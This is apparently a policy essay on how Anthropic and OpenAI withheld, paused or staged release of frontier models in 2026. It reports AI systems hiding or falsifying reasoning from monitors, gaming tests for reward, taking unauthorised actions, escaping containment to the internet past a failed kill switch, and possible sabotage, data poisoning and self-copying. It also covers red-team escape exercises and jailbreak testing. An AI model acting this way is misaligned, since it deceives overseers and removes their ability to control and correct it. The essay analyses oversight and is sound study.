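A company can reverse a decision to withhold a model more easily than it can undo the model's internal use. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic also uses Mythos Preview to generate data. If the company later came to distrust that model, newer models might already have learned from its data.

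Anthropic's risk assessments therefore consider how a model could harm the world from inside the company. A model with wide access might tamper with the results of safety research, for instance. Thezvi lists other routes from the August report, including hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data for future models, and keeping copies of itself running without permission. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cyber incidents. Thezvi thought the analysis concentrated too much on deliberate sabotage. Much of the damage in OpenAI's case was incidental, done by models trying to score well on a test.

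Theft is even harder to reverse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. Withholding a model probably reduces the risk of theft a little, since a model with few users can run on fewer machines. But a thief who took a withheld model would have a capability that outside defenders had never been able to use or prepare for.

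To prevent this, Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The number is evidence of effort, but we can't tell from it how many issues remain or whether a state could still get in.

### Staff who doubt that models can be released

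By late 2026 some employees had begun to doubt that withholding would be temporary. *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026), draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

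They worried most about controlling the models. Companies train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting round safety measures. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

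The sources were anonymous, and accounts from two dozen people can't establish what most employees believe. Some of what they described matches what the companies have published. Anthropic, for example, had reported rare cases of concealment by early versions of Mythos Preview. The claim that testers found some models difficult or impossible to control is harder to check, because nobody outside the companies can test those models. Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

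OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and included its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment.

These concerns cast doubt on plans to release a model later. A company can wait until it has better filters against misuse, but if a model deceives its monitors, the company may not know how to make it safe to sell or to use internally. If staff believe they can't control a model, deleting it, or at least cutting its access to the company's systems, would make more sense than keeping it for their own use.

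### Anthropic's pause on general release

Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches. He announced a delay to the training of the next model at the same time.

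The pause applies to models not yet on general release. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks earlier, and did not withdraw them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that Anthropic's products for that quarter had arrived on schedule, and that the company alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough.

That second objection is more serious. Anthropic has given a reason for the pause and a condition for ending it, which is more than a company does when it just leaves a model unreleased. But without a published test, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic has met the condition. The condition also concerns misuse by customers, and better filters would do little about the loss of control that Mills's sources feared.

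### Who loses when a model stays inside

The most obvious drawback of withholding a model from the few who would do harm is that people who would have used it well can't use it either. A model that finds software flaws could help a hospital repair its network, and one that is better at science could help researchers who don't work for an AI company. Anthropic also loses sales. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

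A less visible drawback is that the public may not know what models exist. When a company releases a model, independent researchers test it, customers complain and journalists write about its failures. None of this happens with a model that only employees can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concluded that governments and the public generally lack basic information about internal use and learn about it only when companies choose to tell them. Anthropic did publish a long assessment of Mythos Preview without putting it on general sale, and it disclosed Model 2 in a Risk Report. But that report, published on 14 August, described the situation on 15 July, and AI is developing fast enough for a month's delay to matter.

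Governments and businesses prepare for the capabilities they have seen. If companies keep their best models internal for a year, outsiders' estimates of what AI can do will be a year out of date. Theft or a competitor's release may then suddenly spread the same capabilities while people still think they are far off.

Withholding a model can also increase a company's advantage over its competitors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study from Apollo Research, argued that companies have a strong incentive to use their best models to automate the work of AI researchers, their scarcest and most valuable labour. The leading company has the best models for this work, which can help it extend its lead.

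As a hypothetical example, suppose a withheld model lets its developer do research 1.5 times as fast, while competitors using public models gain nothing. After a year, the developer has done 18 months' work and is six months further ahead than it would have been. It can then use the resulting model to work faster still. If it had sold the first model to everyone, competitors could have used it to speed up their research too.

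The size of this effect is uncertain. Anthropic reported in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, though it didn't believe the speed had doubled. Thezvi noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, but was ahead by only about a month of normal progress on Anthropic's general capability index. A model may therefore be much more valuable to its developer than its general scores suggest.

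Outside checks on such claims depend heavily on what the company provides. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It also considered evidence that came out later. METR advised Anthropic to survey more employees about their use of the models and to report measures that would give earlier warning.

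### Proofs from models nobody outside can use

In mathematics, the public has received results from models that companies have not released, which complicates the case against withholding. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills reported that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

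Publishing a model's results while keeping the model inside the company works unusually well for mathematics, because mathematicians can check each step of a proof without access to the model and without trusting the company. Publishing a proof is also usually harmless. A company could release a new material or a candidate drug in the same way, although other laboratories would need to run experiments to confirm the result.

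Most of what people want from a model is harder to provide without giving them access to it. A student who needs a tutor, or a programmer working on a company's private code, has to exchange messages with the model and show it things its developer has never seen. In cybersecurity, publishing the model's answer may itself be dangerous, since attackers can use a software flaw until someone fixes it. Even in mathematics, the company decides which problems its model works on and who can use it. A mathematician at Anthropic could try the model on the Riemann hypothesis, while one at a university had to wait to read the proof.

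Some people at the companies would like to extend this approach. Instead of releasing a full model, a company would offer limited applications for business, science or mathematics, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described. That would recover some of the lost benefits and, if the limits held, keep the most dangerous uses out of reach. But the company would still run the full model internally, with all the risks that involves, and choose which benefits the public received.

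The proofs are therefore good evidence that a company can withhold a model without wasting its abilities. They also show how much a company can do with a model that nobody else can inspect. Outsiders can verify a finished proof, but they can learn little from it about how the model behaved while producing it, or what else the company was using the model for.

### Rules for internal use

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal deployment appeared absent. Companies have since added some rules, including Anthropic's review before internal use and its published reports on internal models. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are supposed to have access like an employee's. These evaluators could in principle see a model that the public can't. But according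 to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The wait directly addresses the compounding advantage, which a pause on sales does not. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capability work, and that line is often blurry. For example, a better method for finding a model's mistakes can serve both.

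Amodei wants the law to go further, and has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. Companies would also have to assess the risks before deploying a model internally, and regulators could block the deployment if they found the risks unacceptable. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never put it on sale.

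## Delaying the training of the next model

The risks of internal use begin once a model exists, so a developer can postpone them by training the model later. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's trial 14-day wait delays a new model's use in research, not its training.

### When a delay lowers risk

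A delay lowers risk only if someone uses the time to finish useful work that would otherwise have come too late, such as building a test environment that a model can't escape.

The delay must also postpone the dangerous capability, and putting off one step in training may not do that. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. By that definition, a company that starts a training run late but makes up the time with better methods has not paced its development.

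Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's models will be able to break out of its test environments in ten weeks, and its engineers need twelve weeks to build stronger environments. The company will be exposed for 14 days. Postponing the capability by two weeks would remove the exposure. Postponing a training run by six weeks would reduce the exposure only to 11 days if the capability arrived just three days late. The company could also move engineers from training to security and finish the work in ten weeks, with no delay.

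Delaying a single step can still help if the risk comes from that step. Nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, so a company benefits from securing its computers before a training run even if it reaches the same capability almost on schedule.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept the largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

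The company said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

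Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather evidence about the models' behavior before the largest run went ahead. Astra work that already met the stricter security requirements also continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

OpenAI used the time to isolate model-written code more strongly and to rearrange its networks so that a single break-in would not open a route to the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI acknowledged that the security work had delayed frontier research, so the slowdown probably postponed both one training run and, to some extent, new capabilities.

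On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an internal research model got onto the internet despite the new protections, through a gap in the filtering of website addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had also failed. OpenAI paused training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause with different incidents, but OpenAI's report attributed it to the escape.

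The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. But OpenAI reported that the agents found no route they could trivially exploit while evading its monitors.

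One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, and could have let an attacker run code on other organisations' computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that updated versions of Brotli came out after OpenAI disclosed the problem, so people outside the company also benefited from the pause.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It now trains frontier models without internet access, using stored web pages instead of live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify loosening it, but has not explained what those safeguards would be.

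The September pause meets the test better than the one in the summer. OpenAI had agents attack its systems to find weaknesses, and it removed the internet connection instead of relying on a filter. Stopping internal use probably also slowed research, because staff couldn't use the paused models to help build better ones. But 11 days is short, and work on other models continued. The following week OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and more unauthorised actions. According to Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Astra was not one of the models whose training had stopped, and OpenAI hoped to train its base model further.

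Both times, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, proposed a more formal procedure in which a company would have to document its safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, and OpenAI describes their standard as an aspiration for AI.

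*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, describes how OpenAI would review these documents. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The guidelines would make it harder for one enthusiastic executive to restart a run, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

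### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary.

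Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. They are strengthening the training data and reinforcement learning environments, and replacing outside software with the company's own. Before using major new algorithms in training, the company is also checking whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

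Some of this work has to come before pretraining. Deleting bad data after a model has trained on it doesn't remove the data's influence on the weights. A secure cluster also protects the weights best if it is ready when training begins. However, engineers could continue replacing outside software during a training run, although an attacker might exploit the old software in the meantime.

Research and development continue during the delay, and customers can still use Anthropic's existing models. Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it requires before training the next generation, and it judges for itself whether it has met them. The January date is therefore a target. If the company keeps to that date with the safety and security work unfinished, it will have delayed the risk by six weeks without reducing it much.

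### From six weeks to two or three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, since a company can lose six weeks to its competitors without much changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

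Lifland's estimate depends on Anthropic delaying one pretraining run while continuing its research. A simplified calculation shows how this can reduce 42 days to two or three.

If the next model were the first with some dangerous capability, starting its training run six weeks late would postpone that capability by less than six weeks, because researchers would keep working during the delay. They would find better algorithms, prepare better data and improve existing models with further training. A run that starts in January can use methods that were not ready in November, and the chips set aside for it can be used for other experiments until then.

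If the dangerous capability appears only in a later model, much of the delay's effect comes from researchers having to work without the next model's help. They use an older model for six weeks longer, which slows their work a little. This postpones the capability by roughly 42 days multiplied by the share of progress they lose.

| Progress lost during the six weeks | Postponement of later capabilities |
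|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 days |
| 7% | 2.9 days |
| 25% | 10.5 days |
| 100%, because all research stops | 42 days |

The first two rows roughly match Lifland's range. The table is only an illustration, since a full model also has to account for changes in research speed. If AI keeps speeding up research, researchers can later make up 42 days of lost work in fewer than 42 days.

The most important assumption is that research continues at almost its normal speed. A second is that progress depends little on having this model on time. The delay would matter much more if a dangerous capability required the next pretraining run and no other work in the meantime could compensate. Moving more than 100 people away from capability work could also slow research, perhaps by more than the late start does. Lifland thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the delay.

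The estimate does not measure the benefit of the security and alignment work. Anthropic could postpone dangerous capabilities by only two days and still make the theft of its next model much less likely. But the delay gives almost no extra time to others who must prepare before those capabilities arrive, such as a government writing rules or a hospital repairing its network.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. On that view, even a full six-week delay would contribute only a little.

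### The 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. In the same essay, Amodei described this wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Researchers can keep working with older models during the wait, and safety and security work is exempt.

Lifland estimated how long automation would be postponed if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The median estimate was about two weeks for the full automation of that research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. By this measure, a 14-day wait postpones automation far more than a 42-day delay to pretraining does.

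The rule applies to the use of new models in research, which is how each generation speeds up the next. If one model helps to build a second, which helps to build a third, the rule can delay each step by up to 14 days. The delay to pretraining happens only once and leaves researchers free to use the best model they already have. The same reasoning supports longer waits, and Lifland would go beyond the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

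The estimate depends on Anthropic keeping the rule, which it has so far adopted only as an experiment, and on which models count as advancing the frontier. Developers improve models in small steps, so a rule covering only major new models would let researchers use a slightly weaker version immediately. In the estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

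The wait ends after 14 days, whatever the safety teams have found by then, although Anthropic could choose to extend it. Under OpenAI's proposed safety cases, training would instead resume when senior staff accept the evidence. Lifland's group opposes using safety cases to set the pace of development at present. Lifland thinks contested judgements about risk are hard to avoid because the science of assessing it is immature. A fixed wait needs fewer such judgements, but it can run out before anyone notices a problem. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that appeared later in ordinary use. Two weeks would give testers a better chance of finding such behaviour, but still a poor one if it is very rare.

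The exemption for safety work is useful because it lets safety researchers study and use the new model before the capability teams do. But if the model is misaligned, its first research use would be in the area where sabotage could do the most harm. The safety of the exemption therefore depends on the checks Anthropic makes before approving the model for internal use.

### Checking a delay from outside

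Outsiders can't distinguish a training run that starts six weeks late from one that was always planned for January. They have to take Anthropic's word for the original date, the reason for changing it and what its researchers did in the meantime. A company whose chips arrived late, or whose new algorithm wasn't ready, could describe an ordinary postponement as a safety measure. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this, though its announcement doesn't rule it out.

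Anthropic has a reason to be accurate, because it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and US securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts. This makes it less likely that the company invented the delay, but it is little help in judging whether six weeks was enough, or whether the company could have finished the safety work without stopping anything.

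OpenAI's account of the summer had similar gaps. The company did not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its usual pace, so outsiders couldn't work out how long the largest training run had been delayed.

Embedded evaluators could check some of this. Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company, and Lifland agrees. They could compare the training plan from before the delay with the current one, read the records of what the chips were doing and question the staff. The 14-day wait should be easier to check, since they could look up when training finished and when the company first used the model in a capability experiment. They would still have to judge whether work labelled as safety research was in fact safety research.

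Evaluators' findings would depend on what the company let them see and whether they could return. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times. By then OpenAI's frontier training had been running again for three weeks. Evaluators could confirm that a pause had achieved its purpose only if the company let them test the repairs before it resumed training.

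## Releasing in stages, to selected users first

A developer can release a finished model gradually instead of withholding it. The developer might begin by giving access to a few vetted organisations, or by selling the model with some abilities switched off, and decide before each step whether to go further.

Like a delay in training, a stage of limited release lowers risk only if someone uses the time. The developer can learn how people use the model before millions have it, and build better safeguards while only a small group could misuse it. People who protect computer systems can fix weaknesses before criminals get the same tool. If nobody does such work, the stage mainly gives the first users a commercial advantage.

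These aims call for different first users. Security engineers at a large bank can repair the bank's software, but they won't show the developer how a criminal would try to get round the model's filters. To learn about misuse, the developer needs more ordinary users, or paid testers who imitate attackers. The developer can therefore run a programme for defenders for months without learning whether the model is safe to sell to the public.

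### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the move to hosted access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news stories. The company feared that people would use it for disinformation and spam, so it published the weights of four versions in turn, from smallest to largest. The version with 124 million weights came out in February, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

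During those nine months OpenAI worked with outside researchers to study the larger versions. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, and it found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions. These results made releasing the full model look like a small further step. But OpenAI had already lost some control of the timing, because two researchers from Brown University had published a replication of the full model in August.

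OpenAI couldn't take back any of those steps. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later described release as a gradient. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarise it as running from fully closed models through staged release and hosted access to downloadable weights and full openness, with the developer gradually giving up control. They also describe Toby Shevlane's idea of structured access, which relies on the control developers have over users of hosted models. For hosted models, a stage now usually means giving access to a group of users instead of releasing the weights of a smaller model.

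OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it worried about speeding up a race between developers. Expert forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would each slow the race. OpenAI launched without the extra wait, but it held back the model's ability to interpret images, which it first tried with a single partner, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people.

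### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a blog post had leaked before the announcement through a badly configured publishing system. In the post, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

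On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

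An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack. To test whether Claude Mythos Preview could do this, Anthropic gave it 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each group, and an attempt fully succeeded if the model could run code of its choosing. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

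The test was easier than attacking a real browser. Anthropic had left out the sandbox and other layers that normally contain a break-in, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed in the next version. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It could use four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

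Outside testers tried an early version of the model on simulated networks with no active defenders. It was the first model to complete an attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. However, it failed against a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The results suggest that the model could attack at least small, weakly protected companies on its own. They may understate its ability, because it was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

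Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after general release. It confirmed that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict release. The policy therefore set no condition for lifting the restriction, and Anthropic's leaders were free to decide when the danger had passed.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

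Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

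Anthropic relied on vetting the partners rather than blocking their requests, because defenders often need to do what attackers do. A security engineer, for example, may have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic still monitored the requests for signs of misuse.

This arrangement works only if nobody except the vetted users can get access. VKTR cited a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. If the report is right, the group may have reached a version with fewer restrictions than a public model.

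The risk of stolen accounts grows with the number of partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each partner gives 50 employees access and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. Fifty partners would lose an average of 2.5 accounts a year, and 200 partners would lose 10. Anthropic can close a stolen account on a hosted model, but it has to notice the theft first.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and thought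 that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. A programme with hand-picked partners can't easily grow that large.

### One model, two products

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would require highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, it released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three months before the public release, the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

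On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Filters called classifiers scan requests to Fable 5. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos 5 went first to the Glasswing partners, without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

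Anthropic's statements of 2 June and 9 June are hard to reconcile. The company probably settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise. On 2 June it had said that combining strength with precision was a major challenge, since a defender checking a repair and a criminal planning a break-in may ask for the same thing. Fable 5's classifiers avoid much of that difficulty by diverting legitimate security work as well, and Anthropic acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal. But on 2 June it had also written that robust safeguards did not exist yet, and in the launch announcement it explained only that months of improvement had made them robust enough.

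The test results were encouraging but incomplete. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for many kinds of request, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, so a skilled team with more time might have completed one.

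Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, since it doesn't expect to prevent them all. To catch them, it now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including data from business customers. It promises not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Customers give up some privacy so that Anthropic can offer them a more capable model.

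In early data, the classifiers diverted fewer than 5% of sessions, but most of those could be harmless if attackers are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Fable 5 handles a million sessions a day, the classifiers divert 4% of them, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious session, they divert 39,900 harmless ones along with the 100 malicious ones. Anthropic can reduce the number of harmless sessions diverted by improving the classifiers, but when an honest user and a criminal send identical requests, it has to know who is asking, which is a reason to keep a second version for vetted users.

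The nine weeks between the two launches gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards, so restricting access served at least one purpose of a staged release. The Glasswing partners can't have tested those safeguards much, since Anthropic didn't block their requests. Evidence of how well the safeguards worked had to come from paid testers and bounty hunters. A US government order suspended both products three days after the June launch, and Anthropic later restored them.

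In August Anthropic widened access in another way. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their software for flaws, but couldn't talk to the model or ask it for an attack. They receive a list of findings and suggested repairs. This reduces the need to vet every user, but a description of a flaw is also useful to an attacker. Much software is open source, so anyone can download it and submit it as their own. The approach is safest where Anthropic can confirm that the customer is responsible for the code.

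By October Anthropic had replaced the invitation-only arrangement with a scheme that security teams can apply to join. It has three levels of access, and the Glasswing partners are moving to the one called Specialized Access.

### OpenAI's trusted access programmes

OpenAI began its programme for defenders in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. The programme, which OpenAI calls trusted access, is limited to users it has vetted. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also check compiled programs for malicious code or flaws without the source code. Ordinary GPT-5.4 stayed on general release.

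OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the wider programme. Individuals can verify their identity automatically and then get fewer refusals from existing models. Those who want GPT-5.4-Cyber must provide further evidence that they are defenders, and OpenAI first offered that model to a limited group of security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI may refuse to let customers use its most permissive models with settings that leave it no record of their use.

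In May OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not open the most permissive level to everyone. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how the levels differ with a user who asks for working code that exploits a published flaw, to check that a repair works. The ordinary model refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks which version is installed. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the attack and a vulnerable test system to try it on. If the defender then asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

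The final step is appropriate for a professional hired by the website's owner to test the site, but it would be a crime for almost anyone else, and the two cases are hard to distinguish from the request alone. OpenAI therefore relies on stronger identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved uses. From June it also required individuals with the most permissive access to use phishing-resistant logins. It still prohibits vetted users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

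OpenAI used a similar approach in biology when it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research, on 16 April. In one test with unpublished genetic sequences, the best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence would do, and around the 84th percentile at designing new ones. Such skills could help a company develop a treatment, but researchers worry they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training.

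At first only business customers in the United States could apply for access to GPT‑Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure environment. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. It announced the change together with the date for new prices, and did not link it to any safety finding.

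GPT-Rosalind now has two levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery level covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and is monitored more strictly than the Research level. Only organisations that pass a further review can use the Research level, which has stronger models. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate plan, but a university email address isn't enough to qualify, and approval for one laboratory doesn't cover others.

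### Google's two-week restriction

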